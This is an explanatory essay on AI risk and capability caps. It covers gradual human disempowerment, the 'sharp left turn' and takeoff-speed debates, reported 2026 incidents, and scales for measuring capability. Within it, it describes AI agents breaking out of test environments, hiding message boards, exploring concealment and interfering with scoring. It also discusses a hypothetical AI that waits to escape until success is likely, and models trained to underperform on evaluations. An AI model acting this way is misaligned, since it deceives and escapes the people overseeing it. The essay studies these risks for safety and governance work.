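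*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes two requirements for permanent disempowerment: people must have lost their influence, and they must have permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. Each step can look reversible because people still have those means when they take the step. Suppose an office has 100 officials, each able to train one newcomer a year, and an AI system replaces five officials at a time. After the first step, the office could refill the lost posts within a year. When only five officials are left, refilling the other 95 posts takes five years, even with newcomers training others in turn. After one more step, nobody is left to train newcomers. A cap on step size would treat the last step the same as the first, because both remove five officials.

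*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model of this kind of loss, in which human skill falls sharply once AI capability passes a threshold and recovers much more slowly than it fell. In the model, a society that delegates a task for ten years would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. That estimate seems implausible for skills that people have written down and can still test, and the paper treats the threshold as a hypothesis that long-term studies still need to examine. The paper proposes that people do 20% of tasks without AI, a remedy that doesn't depend on the recovery estimate. At a high level of AI capability, they would keep 92% more of their skill than they otherwise would. This rule is a level cap on delegation, so it limits the total loss as well as the pace.

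Institutions may also have the means to recover but no reason to use them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper set around 2049, proposes a "reversibility threshold" beyond which rebuilding human expertise would cost so much more than continuing to use AI that no institution would choose it. It also warns that a formal procedure for objecting to AI decisions may make institutions seem accountable and encourage them to delegate even more.

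The loss is hard to notice in time because no single event marks it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that people may not notice small decreases in human control over weapons until they have given up their authority. It suggests tracking the same systems over many years to find a trend. An organisation could also work without the AI for a week each year and measure how much it gets done, which would directly test its ability to recover.

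### Objections to gradual disempowerment

The researcher Tom Davidson accepts much of this description but doubts the conclusion. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that if AI systems do what their owners want, people who own capital or hold office will keep their power. They can have AI invest their money, and governments can tax AI systems' earnings. Most people might lose their influence to a few others. He guesses that if researchers solve the technical problem of aligning AI, a future in which *everyone* loses power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

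One reply is that people may keep formal power but lose real control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he no longer decides how to spend the money. This history only partly supports that reply, because British kings lost their power through civil war and revolution as well as slow changes in custom, and people noticed.

Who ends up with the power matters less, though, for deciding whether small steps are safe. If a hundred people control everything, everyone else has lost control, and that loss may be just as hard to reverse.

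Davidson's other main objection is that a gradual process leaves time to respond. People will understand the problem better once it has begun, and they can use AI to help solve it. He also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, since developers would have millions of AI systems working on the problem. But he describes a case in which the time doesn't help. In it, about twenty leading AI companies compete for customers, who prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing. Those who object deploy less AI and gradually lose influence, so fewer and fewer influential people want to hear the warnings that are available.

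Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts leave out resistance. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes each loss worse but not feedback that would slow the process, such as unions, protests, new laws or open conflict. He expects the future to branch, reverse or change suddenly as people respond to what they think AI will do. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth slide into powerlessness, but people could also resist in defence of AI. Jedlička lists attachment among the forces that shape how people respond, and customers protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o.

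### The argument that safety methods will fail abruptly

Even if harm is small and quick to appear, a developer can be misled if the next system differs from the last. Nate Soares of MIRI makes the best-known version of this argument in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicts a "sharp left turn", at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but its good behaviour doesn't. His argument runs as follows:

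1. At some point, an AI will become able to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training in most of the skills involved. It will then be powerful enough to threaten the whole world.
2. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to reason accurately and get things done. An AI that learns these lessons can therefore apply them almost anywhere.
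3. Nothing similar draws its goals towards what people want, because the same reasoning skills serve almost any goal.
4. An AI with almost any goal has reasons to avoid being shut down. As it reasons better, it will find ways around the habits that developers trained into it, such as allowing people to switch it off.
5. Safety methods that worked on weaker systems will therefore fail by default when abilities start to generalise in this way.

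Soares draws an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, and for a long time hunger and sexual desire led people to have them. Once people could reason in general terms, they kept those desires but invented contraception, rather than making descendants their aim. In the same way, a company might train its models to follow instructions and accept being switched off in many simulated worlds, conclude that alignment is easy, and then lose control of a more capable model.

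In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that engineers can correct their mistakes while an AI is too weak to do lasting damage, but that their methods have to work the first time on an AI that could defeat humanity. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair by hand once it has left.

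The claim that reasoning skills transfer widely is the easiest to accept, since language models already apply what they learned from one kind of text to many others. The claim about goals is more doubtful. An AI trained on human writing also learns a lot about what people want, and recognising a bad outcome is often easier than causing one. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. It attributes part of the disagreement to how much supervision each side expects, since an AI may be more likely to stay aligned when people keep checking its work than when it learns and acts alone. The review is still mostly pessimistic about the outcome.

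The evolutionary analogy is also weaker than it first appears, because developers can foresee some failures and change the training, as Soares acknowledges, whereas natural selection could do neither. He still thinks the methods proposed by 2022 mostly failed to address the central problem.

However, an AI can fail suddenly even when its ability grows gradually. Suppose an AI will try to escape only if its chance of success is above one half. That chance is 5% for the first release and rises by 5 percentage points with each new one. The first ten releases behave perfectly, and the eleventh tries to escape. Its ability grew no more than in earlier releases, and their good behavior was no evidence of what it would do. This case requires an AI that already wants to escape, can judge its chances and is patient enough to wait.

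Soares thinks most of the available warning evidence has already appeared, so he admits that sceptics may stay sceptical until it is too late, which he calls an "inconvenient property" of his view. He doesn't count good answers to moral questions as evidence against him, since a model can learn to give them without adopting them as goals. He says he could change his mind if he gained a better technical understanding of intelligence, or if AI passed certain levels of capability without the turn he predicts. But he hasn't specified those levels, so it is hard to tell which results should reassure him.

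### The case for continuous change

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that the transition to very powerful AI will probably be gradual. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, so somebody will build it first. If an extremely capable AI could transform the economy or win a war, a slightly less capable one could do nearly as much. Society would therefore face many of the problems in a milder form first.

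In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano makes this prediction testable by stating that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, far above anything on record, so even his "slow" takeoff would be very fast.

Soares's reply to this kind of argument again comes from evolution. Natural selection works by small changes, yet humans soon flew higher and carried more cargo than any other animal had. His critics answer that natural selection wasn't trying to produce general intelligence, or that what made humans so powerful was culture, which AI developers already have. If intelligence depended mostly on one missing element, finding it could cause a jump. If it depends on many improvements that can substitute for one another, a jump is less likely. (Whether some abilities really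 do appear suddenly in larger models is partly a question of how researchers measure them.)

Continuous progress can still be too fast for anyone to learn from each step. Davidson's 2023 model, described in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, and AI that can do all of them. If a developer released a new AI model every six months, each release would add about 13 percentage points on average. More frequent releases would make the steps smaller but leave less time to study each one.

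In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson showed how a series of small improvements can accelerate. Suppose an AI takes three months to write three research papers, which together halve the cost of running it. The developer can now run two copies. If the next halving takes four papers, the copies finish in two months, and progress accelerates even though each improvement takes more work than the last. If it takes eight papers, they need four months, and progress slows. Progress accelerates only if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the previous one. Evidence from image-recognition software was close to this dividing line, though Davidson warns that the data were noisy and may not apply to more general AI.

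Davidson expected a gradual acceleration but didn't rule out a sudden one. He also worried that a sudden acceleration might come just when safety methods stop working because people can no longer understand what the AI systems are doing, so he proposed two warning signs. The first is that developers make three years' worth of software progress, at the 2020–2023 rate, in less than 18 months. The second is that an AI can complete a wide range of difficult AI research tasks by itself. This second sign could reveal a danger before any acceleration is recorded.

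Gradual progress makes each model more likely to be a useful guide to the next, but it also gives people longer to become dependent on AI before the most dangerous systems arrive. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* therefore concludes that a slow takeoff is more likely to go well but isn't safer in every respect.

### What the incidents of 2026 show about warning signs

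OpenAI called the break-in at Hugging Face a "warning shot", according to The Indian Express. As Christiano's view predicts, AI systems caused real but limited damage, and people could investigate and respond. Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had reached outside networks during internal tests. Unlike the AI in the escape example, the agents didn't hide their behaviour until nobody could stop them.

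But the warnings didn't always come in time. CBS News reports that OpenAI's agents had started another message board in May, on an obscure German wiki. Outside researchers found its roughly 18,000 messages only months later, around the time OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing more advanced models. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that investigated the Hugging Face attack, had access to limited records for six days. They couldn't assess a separate incident in which agents took over some of OpenAI's own systems, because their data didn't cover that period.

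People who agree on the events still disagree about what caused them. Dagens PS' *AI-attack väckarklocka" säger Hugging Face-grundaren* quotes Soares as saying that, in a sense, the model knew its makers hadn't intended the break-in but didn't care. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI hadn't properly restricted the agents, which followed a logical path to an outside server, and that commentators were too quick to accept the industry's account of how powerful the agents were.

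The two explanations call for different precautions. If poor restrictions were the main cause, more secure test environments would prevent most repeats. But if the agents would work around any restriction that kept them from a high score, tighter security would work only until a more capable model got past it. The known facts fit both explanations, since some agents had impossible tasks and looked for other ways to satisfy the test, including interfering with how OpenAI scored them.

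The published accounts of these incidents don't demonstrate a sharp left turn, in which a safety method that worked reliably on weaker models fails as abilities suddenly spread to new fields. The incidents don't rule one out either, because people can study only the misbehaviour they discover, and The Indian Express reports that some agents explored ways to conceal what they were doing. The agents that left tens of thousands of messages behind were relatively easy to catch, so they are weak evidence about how a more careful system would behave.

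## Whether AI capability can be measured on one scale

Whether AI progress looks gradual or sudden depends partly on the scale people use to measure it. The choice of scale also matters for caps, because a developer can promise to stay below a level of capability only if someone can measure that level. To support a cap, a scale has to pass five tests:

- It ranks models correctly, so that a model that can do more gets a higher score.
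- It tracks danger, so that models above the cap are more dangerous than models below it.
- It allows comparison between developers, so that one company's 150 means the same as another's.
- It resists gaming. In marketing, a developer gains by making its model look strong, but under a cap it gains by making the model look weak.
- It gives a reading before the step. A cap on releases needs a score before release, and a cap on training needs one before training ends.

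A level cap requires only that the scale rank models in the right order. A step cap or a speed limit also requires equal distances on the scale to represent equal differences in capability. If each release may add five points, the move from 120 to 125 has to represent about as large a gain in capability as the move from 160 to 165.

### Training compute and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a language model, engineers estimate it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer can calculate this before training begins, and an auditor can check it against the company's computing records.

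Compute is much less useful for ranking models that different companies built in different years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, though it calls the figure speculative. DeepSeek used about 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4 Pro, released nine months later. On Epoch's index of capability, Grok 4 scores 147.1 and V4 Pro 149.7, so the two are roughly level even though Grok 4 took about fifty times as much compute.

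Effective compute is meant to correct for better methods by measuring how much compute an older method would have needed to produce an equally good model. Researchers train a series of models with this older method, plot their performance against compute, and find the point on the curve that matches the new model's performance. If a model trained with 10²⁵ operations performs as well as the older method would with 3 × 10²⁵, its effective compute is 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

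The first company safety policies tied new tests for dangerous abilities to increases in effective compute. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 required tests after every fourfold increase, and at least every three months. OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 set the multiple at two, and Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, set a target of six. A thousandfold increase would have triggered about ten rounds of tests at OpenAI, five at Anthropic and four at Google DeepMind.

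These multiples have since lost most of their importance. Developers found ways to greatly improve a model after its main training, such as teaching it to reason at length before answering, and a curve based on the main training run can miss those gains. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers each new frontier model and defines its thresholds by what a model can help people do. Google DeepMind's 2025 version replaced the sixfold trigger with regular tests. Anthropic added a second trigger, six months' worth of improvements made after training, then rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 around published risk reports.

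A compute cap would also be fairly easy to get around without breaking any rule. A developer could train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation, and make it more capable than its own compute would suggest. Total compute doesn't show what a model was trained to do either, since the same number of operations could produce a model that writes novels or one that designs proteins.

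### A general factor in benchmark scores

Another approach starts from test results. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and he attributed this to a single underlying factor. Researchers have looked for a similar factor in many AI models' scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

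A common method is principal component analysis. It puts all the benchmarks on the same footing and then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. The share of variance explained shows how much of the total variation this one number captures. If there are *k* benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the share is

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*.

With ten benchmarks and a correlation of 0.8, it is 82%.

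David Ilić (2023) reported that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variance in test scores in two collections of models, one of 1,232 and the other of 88. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) found that the first principal component accounted for about 80% of the variance and the first three together for about 97%. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and thought that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling) fitted better than one.

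High shares like these depend on which models the researchers include. Suppose a model's score on each benchmark is its general ability plus a quirk specific to that benchmark, and the quirks have a variance of 1. In a collection that runs from tiny models to huge ones, general ability might have a variance of 9. The correlation between benchmarks is then 0.9, and with ten benchmarks the first component explains 91% of the variance. Among the leading models alone, general ability might have a variance of 1. The correlation then falls to 0.5 and the share to 55%, even though the benchmarks are the same. The lower figure is the relevant one for a cap, because a cap concerns the leading models.

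Models with the same general score can still differ widely in any one ability. If the general factor explains 85% of the variance in hacking scores, the spread in hacking scores among models with the same general score is still 39% as wide as the spread across all models (the square root of 0.15). Greg Burnham of Epoch AI (2025) found a second component that he called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored high on it. Those models were relatively good at working as agents and relatively poor at mathematics and at interpreting images. A single number would rate such a model the same as one with the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

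### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A general factor is hard to calculate when models have taken different tests, as they usually have. Epoch AI reports that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models score close to the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper by Epoch AI researchers, introduced a way to link old tests to new ones, which Epoch uses to calculate the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

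The method comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare pupils who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))).

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4. But ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so to go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

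Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The statistical model doesn't use dates, yet the 2025 paper found that capability had risen in a roughly straight line over time. A sudden acceleration would therefore appear as a bend in the line, which makes the index a natural choice for setting a limit on how fast capability can grow.

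*A benchmark is a sensor* explains that each benchmark is informative over only part of the scale. According to the formula, one more ECI point adds about 5 percentage points to a model's expected ARC-AGI score when the model scores 50%, but only 1 when it scores 95%. Epoch therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, and people have to keep writing harder tests as models improve.

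The index ranks models well when their scores are far apart, but the uncertainty is large compared with the gap between successive releases. GPT-5.5 scores 158.6, with a 90% interval from 156.4 to 165.9. If a rule capped models at 160, OpenAI and a critic could disagree about whether GPT-5.5 complied, because its score is below the cap but the interval extends above it.

The scores also change after publication, because Epoch recalculates the whole index whenever new results arrive. GPT-5 mini scores 142.0 in one edition and 145.8 in a later one. GPT-4 scores 125.8 in one edition and 122 in a later one, dated November 2026, that Globaia displays. A cap written as a bare number could therefore become looser or stricter even if the models stayed the same. It would be safer to define the cap by its distance from a named model and to calculate both scores from the same edition.

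The index is a better guide to a model's rank than to its danger. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capability, lists five groups of benchmarks in the index: coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. None of these groups is specifically about weapons or break-ins. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a highly specialised model may score low even if it is very capable in its own field. Epoch's table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, a system built for research mathematics, without an ECI score, probably because the system has too few results.

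*Frontier Lag* also points out that Epoch uses each model's best result on a benchmark across all settings, such as how long the model may reason, so GPT-5.2 has the same ECI, 153.75, at its lowest and highest reasoning settings. Using the best result makes sense for a cap on what a developer may publish, since users will find the best setting, but it doesn't help a developer that wants to limit risk by offering only the low setting.

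Developers' scores on the index are relatively easy to compare because outsiders can run most of the tests themselves. *Frontier Lag* repeated part of its analysis with a rival index from the company Artificial Analysis, which covered 55% of the papers in its sample, and the first two findings pointed in the same direction. This agreement gives some reassurance that the index ranks models correctly, but the two indices could still share a mistake. People write new benchmarks in response to what current models can and can't do, so the trends in different indices may change slope at the same time for the same reason.

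Epoch's FAQ warns that developers can make their models look better than they are by training for particular benchmarks. A cap would give them a reason to make their models look worse. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which suggests monitoring AI companies with something like the ECI, expects that companies might train models to underperform. It recommends keeping some benchmarks private and briefly retraining each model on the tested tasks, which should reveal any hidden ability. It also recommends that auditors check a company's research for signs that it trained models to underperform.

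*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes by hugobowne, reports that Anthropic combined internal and external benchmarks into a score of this type when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview under its safety policy. Internal benchmarks are harder to train for if outsiders haven't seen them, but outsiders also can't reproduce the score.

### METR's time horizon

ECI points have no meaning outside the index. METR, the non-profit that investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, measures capability in a unit that anyone can understand, which is human working time. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*:

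1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people doing them.
2. It has an AI agent attempt each task several times.
3. It fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length of task at which the curve crosses 50%.

A horizon of four hours means the agent succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person four hours. The agent may finish them much faster.

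An agent that succeeds only half the time is not very reliable. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours, meaning it completes half of the tasks that take a person four hours, and its odds of success double whenever the task is half as long. Its odds are then 2 to 1 at two hours and 4 to 1 at one hour, so its 80% horizon is one hour. To succeed 99% of the time, it would need tasks that take a person less than three minutes. For many products, the 99% horizon matters most. An attacker who can try again after each failure may be able to use an agent even on tasks where it succeeds less than half the time.

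In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. A later correction to its method lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. According to Epoch's FAQ, a gain of 5 points on the ECI corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon when the index began. At that rate, the 24-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 should have multiplied the horizon by about 29, but METR's figures imply a factor of about 61, or 49 if GPT-5's value is lowered by the full 20%. Converting a cap from one scale to the other would therefore be unwise.

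The main problem with time horizons is that the tests have too few long tasks to measure the most capable models. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 version took people eight hours or more, so a few results can change the estimate a lot. Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive because METR has to find skilled people who will spend days or weeks on each one. In 2026, METR could have tested whether a model exceeded an eight-hour cap, but not a forty-hour one.

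Within its range, METR's time horizon is more closely related to some dangers than a general index is. A long break-in or an attempt to escape a developer's control would require an agent to work for many hours without losing track, which is roughly what METR tests. But the test tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, whereas real work often depends on other people and on unwritten knowledge. A model could be better or worse at such work than its horizon suggests.

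### Log-perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure of capability, how well a model predicts text. He argued in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should track this measure and base common limits partly on it. He also released figures that developers usually keep secret.

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token in a text. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives 50% to every correct token has a log-perplexity of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score 0. Lower scores are better, so a cap on capability would set a minimum log-perplexity. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI measures log-perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code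 that it keeps out of training.

Pachocki linked a series of values to abilities that appeared at about the same time. The later values come from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*:

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
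| Below 0.8 (recent models) | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | About 50% | Unknown new abilities |

The typical probability is a geometric mean, equal to e raised to minus the log-perplexity. Small differences multiply over a text, so a fall in log-perplexity from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a correct passage of 100 tokens about 3.3 million times as probable (e¹⁵). To predict code that well, a model has to detect more of what the programmer was trying to do.

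A major advantage of log-perplexity over benchmark scores is that developers can forecast it. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes how the company predicted the model's final loss from training runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. Developers can also measure log-perplexity throughout training and stop the run early. Benchmark scores from partly trained models are a poorer guide, because those models haven't yet been trained to follow instructions.

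Mint quotes Pachocki's own four reservations:

- Companies use different training data and different test texts, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It matters only because new abilities tend to follow when it falls.
- It leaves out progress made after pretraining, the first and longest phase of training. In particular, step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity.
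- Nobody knows the lowest achievable value. Some of what programmers write is unpredictable in principle, and as models approach that floor, smaller improvements in the score will go with larger gains in ability.

The unknown floor makes it hard to say how large a step is. If the floor is 0.6, GPT-4 was 0.31 above it and a model at 0.76 is 0.16 above it, so OpenAI has removed almost half the avoidable error. If the floor is 0.3, it has removed only a quarter. A step cap of 0.05 would allow very different amounts of progress in the two cases.

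Microsoft quickly showed that companies can compare scores if they cooperate. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code and reported 0.819, close to the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison was easier because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Most other companies don't. Suppose a 4,000-byte file becomes 1,000 tokens under one tokenizer and 800 under another, and two models predict the whole file equally well, each with a total −ln *p* of 800. Their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested reporting bits per byte instead, which is 0.29 for both. This solves the tokenizer problem, but companies would still need a shared test text that none of them had trained on. OpenAI's code is also an odd choice for testing other companies' models, because a model could predict it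 badly just because the style is unfamiliar.

This measure would be easier to game than a broad index. A developer close to the limit could leave some code out of its training data, which would make the score worse without weakening the model at biology. It could also stop pretraining just short of the limit and put its effort into the later phases of training.

### Mowshowitz, Ord and Yudkowsky on perplexity

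In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, welcomes OpenAI's perplexity figures but thinks that a measure of pretraining alone misses at least half the picture. He doesn't think scores need to be comparable across companies at first. He considers the change in score between models in the same family most useful, and he wants Anthropic and Google to publish their scores too.

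He also questions whether lower perplexity caused the results in mathematics. Almost everything about AI models improved over the same period, so the two improvements could have coincided without one causing the other. OpenAI has a reasonable partial answer, since models trained to predict text do acquire abilities that nobody trained them for. But that doesn't show that 0.76 was the reason for the mathematical results, rather than better training in reasoning introduced with the same model.

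The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of how the company measured progress. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. The shape matters because OpenAI says progress accelerated steeply in 2026, which is one of its reasons for wanting limits soon. Other companies could test Ord's suggestion by running their old and new models on a larger sample.

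Eliezer Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which value. Pachocki himself says much the same. This is a serious problem for anyone choosing a limit, because a developer can forecast that its next model will reach 0.70 without having any idea what a model at 0.70 can do. A limit could still be useful as a point at which to pause and examine the model, if developers set it at a level where they are confident of surviving unexpected abilities.

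PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites researchers at Google DeepMind, who say a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate. A model can lower its score by learning to predict common mistakes.

### GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 on two scales

On OpenAI's chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. On the ECI, GPT-4 scores 125.8 and GPT-5.2 scores 153.8. That gap of about 28 points is far larger than the uncertainty in GPT-5.2's score, whose interval runs from 151.2 to 160.3. By Epoch's formula, a model at GPT-4's level should score about 2% on ARC-AGI, and one at GPT-5.2's level about 85%. Epoch AI also found dramatic improvements between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the benchmarks people cared about at the time.

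The scales give different results mainly because they measure different things. OpenAI's chart shows the base model after pretraining, while the ECI shows the finished product, including everything the company added later and using as much reasoning as its settings allow. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from these additions, apart from GPT-4.5, which was a larger model.

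A change of tokenizer may also have hidden some progress in pretraining. OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. If the new tokenizer cut the code into 5% fewer tokens, each token would carry more information, and an equally good model's score would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96. A new model that scored 0.91 would then be better than GPT-4. This could explain a modest difference, but hardly one of 28 ECI points.

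If companies had agreed in 2023 that no model should go far below GPT-4's log-perplexity, the agreement would have allowed almost everything OpenAI released in the next three years. An agreement based on the ECI would have caught that progress, but only after a company had trained the model and could already use it internally. Perplexity can give some warning of the next jump in pretraining, so the two measures complement each other fairly well.

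| Scale | Ranks models | Tracks danger | Comparable between developers | Resists gaming | When it gives a reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and effective compute | Poorly when methods differ | Weakly | Raw compute yes, effective compute with difficulty | Poorly, because of distillation and later training | Before training |
| General factor | Well across all models, less well among the best | Weakly | Yes, on the same benchmarks | Only as well as its benchmarks | After training |
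| ECI | Well, to within several points | Indirectly | Yes | Better with private benchmarks | After training |
| METR's time horizon | Well, up to about 16 hours | More directly for agents | Yes, if one body runs the tests | Better with private tasks | After training, and slowly |
| Log-perplexity | Only for pretraining | Indirectly | Only with shared text and units | Poorly, because of later training | During training, with a forecast before |

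### Abilities that appear suddenly

Pachocki calls the new abilities "emergent", a word that researchers have argued about for years. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) uses it for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, so they can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, small versions of GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers, but somewhat larger ones could. The paper lists dozens of such cases.

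Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) asked in their title, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the jumps often come from the way researchers mark the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the answer right with probability *p*¹⁰:

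| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left column rises steadily, while the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, GPT-3's sudden improvement in arithmetic became gradual. They also found that over 92% of the apparent cases of sudden improvement in a large collection of benchmarks came from two scoring methods, one of which requires an exact match. Small tests can also make improvement look sudden, because a model with a 0.1% success rate will usually get all of 100 questions wrong.

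This explains many of the jumps well, but it is less reassuring about safety than it sounds, because all-or-nothing marking is often appropriate outside a test. An attacker who completes nine of the ten steps needed to steal a hospital's data may still get none of it. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument implies that a suitable measure could have warned people in advance, but someone has to find that measure before the jump.

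Later work has supported parts of both positions. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) trained models of different sizes on the same text and compared them by loss instead of size. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, even with marking schemes that gave partial credit. This is probably the best independent support for Pachocki's view. But the models were all trained on the same text and hadn't gone through the extensive later training that separates GPT-5.2 from GPT-4.

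Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) found a way to predict some jumps in ability. They retrained small models on a few examples of a task, which made the ability appear in weaker models. By varying the number of examples and extending the trend, they could in some cases predict the jump for a model with up to four times as much compute. That is enough warning for a moderate step but not for a large one. The method works only for abilities that someone has thought to test, and Pachocki warns that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones.

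### Hacking ability in 2026

Scores on a general capability scale can rise smoothly even when a specific danger, such as hacking ability, increases suddenly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has an ECI of 149.6. Opus 4.6 followed ten weeks later with 155.6, and Claude Fable 5 four months after that with 161.0. The second ECI increase was slightly smaller than the first, at 5.5 points compared with 5.9, and took longer.

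Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, and restricted it because of its hacking ability. The company's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) reports a test of whether models could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Fable 5 is only a rough stand-in for Mythos Preview on the ECI, because it is a later model with safeguards, but no one would have expected such a change in this one skill from the general scores.

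Some tasks succeed only if every step does, which could explain much of why AI capabilities sometimes seem to jump suddenly. If an attack has ten steps and a model's reliability at each rises from 60% to 90%, its chance of completing the attack rises from 0.6% to 35%. A large but unremarkable improvement at each step makes success almost sixty times as likely.

Based on the same numbers, a model may become dangerous before the jump. A model that succeeds 0.6% of the time looks harmless in a test of 50 attempts. But if an attacker can make 1,000 independent attempts cheaply and without getting caught, the chance that at least one works is 99.8%. The danger of a given score therefore depends on how many attempts the deployment allows, which no capability scale measures. Here, a limit on use can make up for uncertainty about capability.

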